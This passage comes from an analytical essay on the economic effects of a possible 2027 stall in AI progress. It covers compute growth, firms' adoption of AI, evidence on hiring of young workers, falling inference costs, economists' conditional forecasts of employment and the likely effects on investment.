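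The second equation shows how much this matters. Suppose that research depends on compute alone, that compute had been growing 3.55-fold a year and that β is 1. In a normal year, methods would improve about 3.3-fold. With no growth in compute, they would still improve 2.2-fold in the first year. If index scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, 2027 would look like this:

| Growth of compute in 2027 | Progress under the long-run rule | Progress in the first year | Gain on the index in the first year |
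|---|---|---|---|
| 3.55-fold | 100% of trend | 100% of trend | 14 points |
| 1.4-fold | 27% | 49% | 6.9 points |
| None | 0% | 32% | 4.5 points |

Even a complete freeze would narrowly avoid a stall, which is a gain below 3.5 points, but this depends on β, which nobody has measured well. At a β of 2, a freeze would reduce the gain to about that threshold. METR's NanoGPT data suggest a much lower β, because the human effort needed for each 1% improvement stayed about the same while the training time halved. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, but a low β would make the first year of a shortage milder.

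These figures don't include help from AI. If better methods supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and now improve three times as fast, progress would continue at 1.5 times the old pace even if training runs stopped growing. On Ord's lower estimate, it would continue at 0.9 times the old pace. Freezing experiment compute as well would reduce either figure by up to about a quarter over the year, if labour and compute matter equally. That leaves roughly 1.1 or 0.7 times the old pace, provided AI help grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Other companies may be getting less help from AI than Anthropic, in which case they would slow down more.

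Chips that failed to arrive in the second half of 2027 would, like late data centres, mostly hold back the models of 2028. By the end of 2027, a physical shortage would probably have slowed progress by half at most. It would cause a stall only if compute stopped growing almost completely near the start of 2027, ideas quickly got harder to find and AI gave researchers much less help than METR believes.

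## From what models can do to what happens to jobs

If a chip shortage or a failed training run slowed AI progress in 2027, most employers would not notice for some time, because they use only part of what AI can already do. A stall's effect on employment depends on how quickly firms adopt existing models and what they do with the time they save.

### From a task to a payroll

Suppose 12 clerks at a wholesaler spend a third of their working week matching suppliers' invoices to orders, and a model learns to do this task. Nothing changes for the clerks until the wholesaler buys a product built on the model, connects it to its accounts and lets it handle real invoices. Even then, output per clerk won't rise if the clerks spend the saved hours checking the model's matches. If it does rise, the wholesaler has up to four clerks' worth of time to spare. It can leave up to four vacancies unfilled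 as clerks leave, or keep all 12 clerks and take on more customers.

For a new AI ability to change employment, firms have to use it, that use has to raise output, and the higher output has to affect their hiring decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), explains that AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but can also raise demand for labour by making workers more productive. The Treasury concludes that nobody can measure the net effect yet, partly because firms' use of AI is still modest.

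The adoption lag is the delay between a model being able to do a task and firms using it for that task. Output and hiring then take more time to change.

### How many firms use AI

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In France, Genre and Parpais (2026) of the Banque de France found that 67% of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI early in the year. The higher figure doesn't mean that France is ahead, because the French survey left out small firms and counted firms that were only experimenting. In a related study by the bank of about 6,000 firms, only about 600 described their use as intensive.

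Surveys of workers have the same problem. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily.

Among the French firms that used AI, 31% said they had already seen productivity gains. The firms reporting gains made up about a fifth of all the firms in the survey.

### Why firms take so long

When Genre and Parpais asked what kept firms from using AI more, 38% named a lack of use cases as the main obstacle. That could mean that AI can't do the firm's work, or that nobody there has worked out which work it could do. A stall would keep the first kind of firm from using AI more, but the second kind could still find uses for existing models.

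Reliability matters because someone has to check a model's work. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and a model gets it right 80% of the time. If checking takes 10 minutes and the person redoes the failures, the person's average time falls to 22 minutes. If checking takes 45 minutes, it falls only to 57, so the model is hardly worth using.

Firms also have to reorganise. Genre and Parpais conclude that the main challenge now is using AI to improve how a firm works, more than adopting it. The firms in their survey expect larger productivity gains and a moderate fall in employment over the next three years.

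Legal requirements and lack of trust can delay adoption even when a model is good enough to do the work. If the law requires a qualified auditor to sign a firm's accounts, the firm still needs the auditor. A bank may run a new system alongside the old one for a year before relying on it.

The cost of adopting AI includes connecting the model to old software and training staff, as well as the price of the model. Falling prices can slow adoption, because customers may put off signing up if a better and cheaper service is only weeks or months away (Tom's Hardware, *The price of AI is crashing*). A stall would weaken that reason to wait, so some firms might adopt sooner.

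### Programmers write more, but ship only somewhat more

The most detailed evidence on output comes from programming. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output within a year. The measure of output was pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The company put no limit on AI use, so its results are probably better than most firms could expect.

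The company's records covered 802 developers. Among the 564 who were active in at least three months, average pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and reaching the target took ten months. To separate AI's effect from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase, of which about 12% came at once and the rest as the developer used AI more.

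The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the most productive may also have been the keenest users. Two stricter statistical methods gave increases of only 14% to 18%, and one of those increases was not statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but they accept that its exact size is uncertain.

There were soon too few reviewers for the extra code. Pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, but the reversal rate would not reveal code that works now and is hard to maintain later. The gain was also much larger in newer code than in code from before 2022, where it was too small to distinguish from zero.

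Developers can submit many more pull requests without releasing much more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Using all three generations of coding tools increased commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose but total use of new apps did not.

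The researchers explain this with a weak-link model, in which AI speeds up some stages of production while people still limit the others. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. With the two weighted equally, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the formula is:

Y = (0.5 × X^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

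In this model, AI's contribution and human effort both start at 1. If human effort stays there, doubling AI's contribution raises finished output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and any further increase adds almost nothing. If software firms work this way, they would lose little output from a stall in AI models' ability to write code. But better AI models might also take over reviewing and releasing software, and a stall would delay that.

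The method can't rule out that developers adopted AI just as they were about to do more work anyway, though adopters and the developers matched to them had similar trends beforehand. It also misses software that companies build for internal use. Neither study measured whether firms employed fewer programmers.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Employers can reduce their staff without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer beginners, so young workers are a natural group to check for early effects. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US workers each month through June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could affect.

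After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by 4%.

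Several details are consistent with AI having an effect. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. It came from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. It also remained when the researchers excluded technology firms or computing jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless say they have not shown that AI caused the fall. The difference between the most and least exposed groups halves, from 18 percentage points to nine, when they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. Some of the fall may also reflect the end of a pandemic boom, since the most exposed occupations gained 13 points on the least exposed up to mid-2020 and have since lost 30. The biggest problem for claims about the whole country is that the gap is much smaller in a large government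 survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the survey, which is not statistically different from zero.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed. One rival explanation is interest rates, which began rising in March 2022. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them barely changes the Stanford team's estimate. But the team's measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected office work.

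The French and Canadian studies used different measures, so the table is useful for comparing directions, not sizes:

| Study | What it measures | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US | Employment, ages 22 to 25 | down 11% | up 10% |
| Banque de France | Permanent hires, ages 21 to 29 | down 28.3% | down 7.5% |
| Statistics Canada | Hiring rate, ages 15 to 29 | from 3.2% to 3.0% | from 4.0% to 3.3% |

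The French study combined administrative records of hiring from 2019 to March 2026 with the central bank's survey of AI use. The fall in exposed jobs amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year, according to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*. Hiring of young people in exposed jobs fell by 22.1% across all contract types, so firms did not simply switch to temporary contracts (Journal du Net, *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*).

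But fewer people left those jobs too. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that 23% fewer permanent contracts ended, and that firms using AI intensively had no significant fall in total employment compared with other firms. The researchers did not measure each firm's AI use until early 2026, after the differences in hiring had appeared, so they could not establish that AI caused them.

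In Canada, hiring fell more in the jobs least exposed to AI, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were causing the decline. Statistics Canada used labour force surveys going back to 2006 and compared the six months before ChatGPT with the six months before August 2026. Hiring in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have been correcting earlier over-hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Tariffs and immigration also affected hiring.

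The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting jobs highly exposed to AI, while workers still leave those jobs at about the same rate as other jobs. That resembles the American pattern, but the Bank dates the increase in risk from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

A weak job market could explain much of the rest. A St. Louis Fed study, covered in Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*, found that a shortage of openings added 2.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate among 18- to 24-year-olds between April 2023 and late 2025. Employers' shift towards AI-related roles and specialised skills added 1.1 points.

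AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some American occupations, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. Any reduction so far was mostly due to models weaker than today's. Firms still adopting those models could keep hiring fewer beginners for years after a stall.

### Benchmarks and real work

If benchmarks overstate what models can do in an office, adoption is slow partly because the models lack ability. Naam makes this case in *The Real World vs the Graphs* with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At 80% success, the models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's chart from the models' index scores would give roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

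Part of the gap may come from how people measure the length of a task. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures reflect experts' speed, the real gap could be only three- to fourfold. The two companies' researchers may also give AI unusually difficult work, while much of a bookkeeper's day consists of tasks shorter than 16 minutes.

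METR (2026) warns against reading too much into its own chart. It found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen. Lee (2026) adds in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks hard enough for the model. The test's tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, while real tasks often depend on other people and can change halfway through.

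A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would close in around three years at one doubling every seven months. People often cite this kind of exponential growth in reply to Naam, but Naam's OpenAI data show much slower growth. In a stall, the gap would remain, and firms would have to redesign their work around models that can't handle the messier parts of it.

### Would AI keep getting cheaper?

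Even if the best models stopped improving, firms could use them for more tasks if they became cheaper. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model could do it for 0.04 cents a question (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

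The rate varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of maths problems and a 3.23-fold fall on another. Epoch AI also assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest model, which few firms do. Some developers may also train their models specifically for the tests.

The cost also falls faster when models have only recently reached that score. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that it falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. This may be because the first company to reach a score can charge extra until its competitors catch up, though Epoch AI did not test this. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that competition stops lowering prices once they are competitive, while better methods can keep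 lowering them.

Here is what a task that costs $10 at the end of 2026 would cost later at three rates:

| What continues | Yearly fall | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average trend | 13-fold | $0.77 | $0.06 |
| The slower trend for older abilities | 4.7-fold | $2.14 | $0.46 |
| Only cheaper compute, at Nesov's rate | 1.4-fold | $7.14 | $5.10 |

If scaling stalls because returns fall, developers would still have chips and researchers, and could use them to make existing abilities cheaper. The middle row is a reasonable guess for that case, but it is probably too optimistic after a few years, because older abilities have been getting cheaper partly through small versions of newer models. If scaling stalls because inputs are scarce, the bottom row is more likely, and a severe chip shortage could even raise prices.

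The difference between these rows would hardly matter for many office tasks. The developers in He's study spent an average of $856 a month on their main AI tool in April 2026, which is little compared with a programmer's salary. Cheaper models would matter more for tasks such as reading every page of a million old contracts, which are worth doing only if each page costs almost nothing.

### An illustration with invented numbers

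Suppose that at the end of 2026 AI can do 40% of all work tasks, measured by the time they take people, and that firms use it for a fifth of those. AI then does 8% of all tasks. Suppose also that by the end of 2030 firms use AI for two fifths of the tasks it can do. If progress has stalled and AI can do 45% of all tasks, it does 18% of all tasks. If progress has continued and AI can do 60%, it does 24%.

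AI's share of tasks therefore rises by 10 points with a stall and by 16 points without one, so 63% of the rise happens either way. If Naam is right and all the feasible shares are too high by the same factor, every total shrinks but the 63% stays the same. Other changes make more difference:

| Change to the example | AI's share of tasks with a stall | With continued progress | Part of the rise that happens either way |
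|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 24% | 63% |
| Firms use AI for only a fifth of newly feasible tasks | 17% | 20% | 75% |
| Use rises only to a quarter | 11.3% | 15% | 46% |
| Progress makes 80% of tasks feasible | 18% | 32% | 42% |
| A stall holds use down to 30% | 13.5% | 24% | 34% |
| A stall speeds use up to 50% | 22.5% | 24% | 91% |
| By a later date, use reaches 70% and progress makes 90% feasible | 31.5% | 63% | 43% |

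Most of the rise happens with or without a stall, unless use grows to less than about 27% or continued progress would have made more than 70% of tasks feasible. This result is most fragile if adoption depends on better models. If firms would reach 40% use with continued progress but less than about 36% after a stall, the stall prevents most of the rise.

Nobody has good evidence on whether adoption would continue if models stopped improving. In He's study, developers' output kept rising as they used AI more, which suggests that it could. But better models came out during the same months, and the researchers could not separate their effect from that of experience.

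The effect of automation on jobs also depends on how much more firms sell. In the original example, the work left for people falls from 92% of tasks to 82% with a stall and 76% without. If sales stayed flat, firms would need 11% fewer staff with a stall and 17% fewer without. If sales grew by 3% a year over the four years, firms would need about as many staff as before with a stall and 7% fewer without. With that growth, a stall could prevent all of the job losses even though it prevented only six points of the 16-point fall in people's share of tasks.

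## Employment forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists forecast US growth, employment and inequality under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Their forecasts imply that a stall would change the long-run outlook for jobs only slightly, if "slow progress" is a fair description of a stall.

### Forecasts that start with "if"

A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if a stated event occurs. Suppose a café owner expects 40 customers tomorrow if it rains and 80 if it stays dry, and thinks there is a 25% chance of rain. Her overall forecast is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 80, or 70 customers. It would rise by 10 if she learned that it will stay dry and fall by 30 if she learned that it will rain. The fall is larger because she thought rain was less likely.

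If AI stalls, employment forecasts should change a lot for someone who had expected rapid progress and mass unemployment, but only a little for someone who already thought slow progress likely.

A conditional forecast doesn't isolate an event's effect, because it can also reflect whatever caused the event. If AI progress stalled because investors had panicked, the panic would eliminate jobs too, and a forecaster might include those losses in the forecast.

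### Who took part

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) is a study by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues. Its lead authors work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI specialists, of whom 147 completed the survey. After checking eligibility, they kept 69 economists, 27 people who work in the AI industry and 25 who work on AI policy. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

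The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. That probably made the answers more careful, but the 3% response rate could have biased the results considerably. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for experience and continent, which changed the results little. They couldn't correct for the possibility that people willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts have different views about AI from those who declined. They also invited every winner of the Nobel prize in economics, but only two people in the final sample came from their "well-known" group.

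### The three scenarios

Each scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than all freelance engineers |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research in months or days |
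| Robots | Can unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

The scenarios count an ability only if AI can use it as cheaply and reliably as people do. They don't specify how widely AI is adopted, so firms in the rapid scenario might still use it for very little. Progress could be fast in software and slow in robotics, so participants estimated which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best overall match.

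The other groups gave similar averages. Superforecasters thought slow progress a little more likely (45.0%), and AI specialists gave rapid progress 16.1%. But individual forecasts varied widely. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario less than about 17%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

### What the economists expect

These are the median economist's forecasts for 2030. The growth rates are yearly averages from 2025 to 2029. Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and equipment used to produce it.

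| Measure | Recent value | Overall forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
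| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |

The forecasts for 2050 assume the same three scenarios for 2030. The growth rates are averages from 2045 to 2049:

| Measure | Overall forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Growth in total factor productivity | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
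| Growth in output per hour | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Labour force participation | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 75.0% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 40.0% | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% |

The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, is more informative here than the unemployment rate. Someone who loses a job to AI and gives up looking for work leaves the labour force and no longer counts as unemployed. This is how economists can expect unemployment of only 6% in 2050 after rapid progress, while also expecting participation to be seven points below its 2026 level of 62%.

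Karger and colleagues attribute 4.2 points of that seven-point fall, or about 60%, to AI. They subtract the 2.8-point fall in participation forecast for the slow scenario, where they assume that AI displaces few people. The remaining 4.2 points come to about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million.

However, the slow scenario is an odd baseline. The Congressional Budget Office expects labour force participation to average 62.1% in the late 2040s, almost three percentage points above the economists' forecast for slow progress. Either the economists are much more pessimistic about ageing and immigration, or they expect even slow AI progress to push people out of work. In the second case, AI accounts for more than 60% of the fall.

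The same fall in labor force participation can be good or bad news. Some economists wrote that AI might make people rich enough to prefer leisure, while others worried that workers would drop out because their skills had become useless.

The forecasts imply that a stall would leave more people in work and give workers a larger share of output, but the typical household would have about 8% less income in 2050 than with rapid progress. The median economist expects real median household income that year to be about $92,000 after slow progress and $100,000 after rapid progress. The median forecast for workers' share of output is 52% after slow progress and 45% after rapid progress.

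### Why they expect so little to change

The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet the overall growth forecast is barely above the recent rate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study for general readers, lists slow adoption as the economists' most common reason. Electricity, cars and personal computers were all in use for decades before they raised productivity much. Some economists also expected ageing populations, trade wars and lower immigration to offset part of the gain from AI, or shortages of power and chips to limit it.

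These are good reasons for caution about 2030, but weaker ones for 2050, when firms will have had twenty years to adopt the AI of 2030. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's design may also have pulled the forecasts towards past trends, because it prominently displayed historical data while participants answered.

The forecasts for work hours also provide a rough check on the previous section's example, in which 63% of the rise in AI's share of tasks happened even with a stall. In the economists' slow scenario, the share of work hours that people spend using AI rises by 4.7 percentage points by 2030 and 21.7 by 2050, compared with 9.6 and 41.4 under moderate progress. The slow scenario therefore has about half the increase of the moderate one, somewhat less than the 63% in the example. Hours assisted by AI are not the same as tasks done by AI, but both depend on adoption.

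### How much a stall would move the forecast

We can treat these forecasts like the café owner's. Weighting the participation rates for 2050 by the economists' probabilities gives:

0.386 × 59.2 + 0.474 × 57.0 + 0.140 × 55.0 ≈ 57.6%

If rapid progress becomes impossible, its 14% has to go to the other two scenarios. Sharing it out in proportion raises slow progress to 45% and moderate progress to 55%. The same sum for GDP growth is in the last column:

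| What we learn | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Participation in 2050 | GDP growth in the late 2040s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 47% | 14% | 57.6% | 2.6% |
| Progress won't be rapid | 45% | 55% | 0% | 58.0% | 2.4% |
| Progress will be slow | 100% | 0% | 0% | 59.2% | 2.0% |

Ruling out rapid progress raises the economists' forecast of the participation rate by only 0.4 percentage points, or about 1.1 million people in today's population, because they already thought rapid progress unlikely. Assuming that progress will certainly be slow raises the forecast by 1.6 points, or about 4.4 million people. For 2030, the same assumption raises it by only 0.7 points, because the scenarios have less time to diverge.

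The sums are approximate because medians, unlike averages, don't combine exactly in this way. For example, if there is an 86% chance that participation will be 60% and a 14% chance that it will be 40%, the average is 57.2% but the median is 60%. The median for each scenario can also come from a different economist. When the economists gave an overall forecast directly, their median was 58.3%, not the calculated 57.6%. Certainty of slow progress would raise that direct forecast by only 0.9 points.

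Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty within a single scenario. Under rapid progress, the economists' typical 80% range for participation in 2050 runs from 45.5% to 61%. That range is 15.5 points wide, about ten times the larger change. Its top is above the median forecast for slow progress, so participation could be higher under rapid progress than economists expect it to be under slow progress.

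The starting probabilities may also be out of date. Between 9 February and 2 March 2026, a separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as much as in the main study, and slow progress only 25%. When that panel's median probabilities are scaled to add up to 100%, forecast participation in 2050 is 57.9%. It would rise by 2.1 points to 60.0% if progress were certain to be slow, a larger change than in the main study because this panel thought slow progress was less likely. The two panels contain different people, so the difference may not mean that anyone changed their mind. But models improved quickly during the rest of 2026, and economists who answered today would probably give slow progress an even lower chance.

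### Where the 5% comes from

Karger and colleagues measured the value of knowing the scenario more formally. They split the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, into two parts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

The share of variance that lies between scenarios would be 100% if each scenario led to one definite outcome, because learning the scenario would then reveal the outcome. It would be zero if every scenario had the same average outcome, in which case learning the scenario would not change the central forecast.

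For some measures, including GDP growth, participation and wealth, the economists gave low, middle and high forecasts, both overall and assuming rapid progress. The researchers fitted a curve to each set of three. They had no low and high forecasts for slow or moderate progress, so they combined those two scenarios and calculated the spread the combined scenario would need for the rapid and overall forecasts to be consistent. They then pooled all the economists' curves and calculated the two parts of the variance.

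Differences between scenarios accounted for only 5.1% of the variance in forecast GDP growth up to 2030. The median forecasts give nearly the same share. They average about 2.33% growth under slow and moderate progress, which together have a probability of 86%, and 3.3% under rapid progress, which has a probability of 14%. The difference is 0.97 points, so the variance between the two groups is 0.86 × 0.14 × 0.97², or about 0.113. Dividing this by the total variance of 1.494², or about 2.23, gives 5.1%.

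For labor force participation, differences between the scenarios accounted for 3.2% of the variance in forecasts for 2030 and 3.7% for 2050. The method can produce a much higher share. In an invented example in the paper, two forecasters expect growth of 6% to 8% with rapid progress and 2% to 2.4% without it, and 89% of the variance lies between scenarios. The share is small in the actual forecasts because economists expect AI to make a modest difference and are very unsure about everything else.

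A share of 5% means that knowing whether progress would be rapid would help a forecaster only a little. On average, it would reduce the standard deviation of the growth forecast from 1.49 points to about 1.46.

But this understates the value of knowing about a stall, because the method combines slow and moderate progress and so measures only the value of knowing whether progress will be rapid. Treating slow and moderate progress as separate scenarios, and using the median forecasts to estimate the gap between them, raises the share to about 8.5% for growth in 2030 and about 6% for participation in 2050, though most of the uncertainty remains.

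The same method can separate each economist's uncertainty from disagreement between economists. About 79% of the variance in forecasts of growth to 2030 came from individual economists' uncertainty about what would happen within a scenario. Another 16% came from disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how fast AI would progress. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the economic effects of AI rather than how fast it will progress.

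Economists disagreed widely about the chance of slow AI progress, but this hardly affected their growth forecasts because most of them expected similar growth in every scenario. Such disagreement would have a much larger effect on the forecasts of people who expect AI to transform the economy. Some economists may also have pictured different AI capabilities in the same scenario, such as brilliant software with clumsy robots. If so, part of their disagreement about AI's effects came from different assumptions about what AI could do.

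### Is slow progress the same as a stall?

The slow scenario was a reasonable forecast for 2030 when the survey began in October 2025, but by late 2026 the best models had already met or passed parts of it. One of its conditions is that AI can complete half of the software tasks that take a person a day. That condition looks close to met, because METR's wide range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 included a full working day, and stronger models have come out since. OpenAI's breakthrough results in mathematics are well beyond the good literature review that the scenario describes.

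Other parts are harder to judge, because the definition requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as people. In Naam's data on real work at OpenAI, models were reliable only on tasks far shorter than a day. A strict panel could decide that today's models haven't reached even the slow scenario, while a lenient one could decide that software has already passed it.

If AI stalled at its 2027 level, experts in 2030 might place the world somewhere between the slow and moderate scenarios. If they considered the two labels equally accurate, forecast participation in 2050 would be about 58.1%. The stall would then raise the original weighted forecast by 0.5 points, less than a third of the 1.6 points in the table.

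The dates don't match either, because the test for a stall ends in December 2027, three years before the scenarios apply. A stall in 2027 could end, as OpenAI's earlier plateau in pretraining did, perhaps in time for moderate progress by 2030. This also makes a stall weaker evidence for slow progress than assumed in the table. The 59.2% figure is best read as the forecast for a lasting stall, with AI capabilities staying near the low end of what models can do now.

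### Economists who expect almost nothing, or far more

Published estimates of AI's effects vary much more than the survey's medians. In the literature that Karger and colleagues review, Daron Acemoglu is the most sceptical. He estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks that AI can affect are worth little or cannot yet be automated reliably. Alexander Arnon, using the Penn Wharton Budget Model, expects AI to make GDP 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075.

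Among the moderate forecasts, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. They think this gain will probably be temporary unless AI also automates the production of new ideas. Filippucci and colleagues estimate 0.25 to 0.6 points and point out that industries with little use for AI would limit growth across the economy. If a law firm can draft contracts in seconds but a hospital still needs as many nurses, nursing becomes a larger share of total costs, and faster drafting adds less and less to growth.

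At the other extreme, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models in which AI automates both production and research. More output pays for more AI, which produces more ideas and still more output, so growth keeps accelerating. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They list regulation and physical limits among the possible obstacles. In a separate model of such an economy, Korinek finds that productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains.

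Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist gives only a 10% chance that unemployment will exceed 9.9% in 2030.

These differences affect how much a stall should change forecasts. If Acemoglu is right, a stall would remove almost no gain, because ten years of AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7%. If the models of accelerating growth are right, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether AI can replace people in nearly all work. Suppose someone gives that a 14% chance and expects participation to fall to 20% if it happens and to be 58% otherwise. Their overall forecast is 52.7%, and ruling out that scenario would raise it by 5.3 points, about 13 times the 0.4-point increase for the surveyed economists.

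But a stall before 2028 couldn't rule it out, because researchers might still find another way to build such systems in the more than two decades left until 2050. So even someone with these views should raise their forecast by less than the full 5.3 points.

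## What a stall would do to investment, prices and public life

The surveyed economists expect more people to be working in 2050 if AI progresses slowly than if it progresses rapidly. But a stall could eliminate jobs in its first year or two, because companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year expecting models to keep improving. Whether they would stop investing depends on why progress stalled.

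### If developers can't get enough chips or power

If scaling stalled because inputs were scarce, developers would keep ordering chips, so chip factories would run at full capacity and builders would keep working on data centres. Anyone who already owned chips could charge more for them, which would reassure their lenders. Few people who build or supply data centres would lose their jobs.

Most of the harm would fall on AI's customers, who would face higher prices and usage limits and might lose access to the best models. Suppose an insurer can process a claim for $5 with a clerk or $2 with AI. The insurer would still use AI if its price doubled to $4, but if it tripled to $6, the clerk would be cheaper and would probably keep the job. The same increase would hardly affect a software company, because coding tools cost so little compared with a programmer's salary. A chip shortage would therefore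 mainly protect low-paid work where AI saves little money, and only until chips became plentiful again.

Makers of phones and PCs would also keep paying more for memory. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that prices had already risen for memory and other data-centre inputs.

An earthquake or blockade in Taiwan would stop investment because there would be few chips to buy. Car and phone manufacturers would run short of chips as well.

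### If more compute stops helping

Suppose that in mid-2027 two leading developers each train a model with ten times the usual compute, and each model is hardly better than the last. The developers would have little reason to pay for another tenfold increase, so they would cancel or postpone orders. Nvidia would then need fewer wafers from TSMC and less memory from SK hynix. Electricians who finished one data centre would have no new one to work on. Share prices would fall as soon as investors heard the news, well before most of the layoffs.

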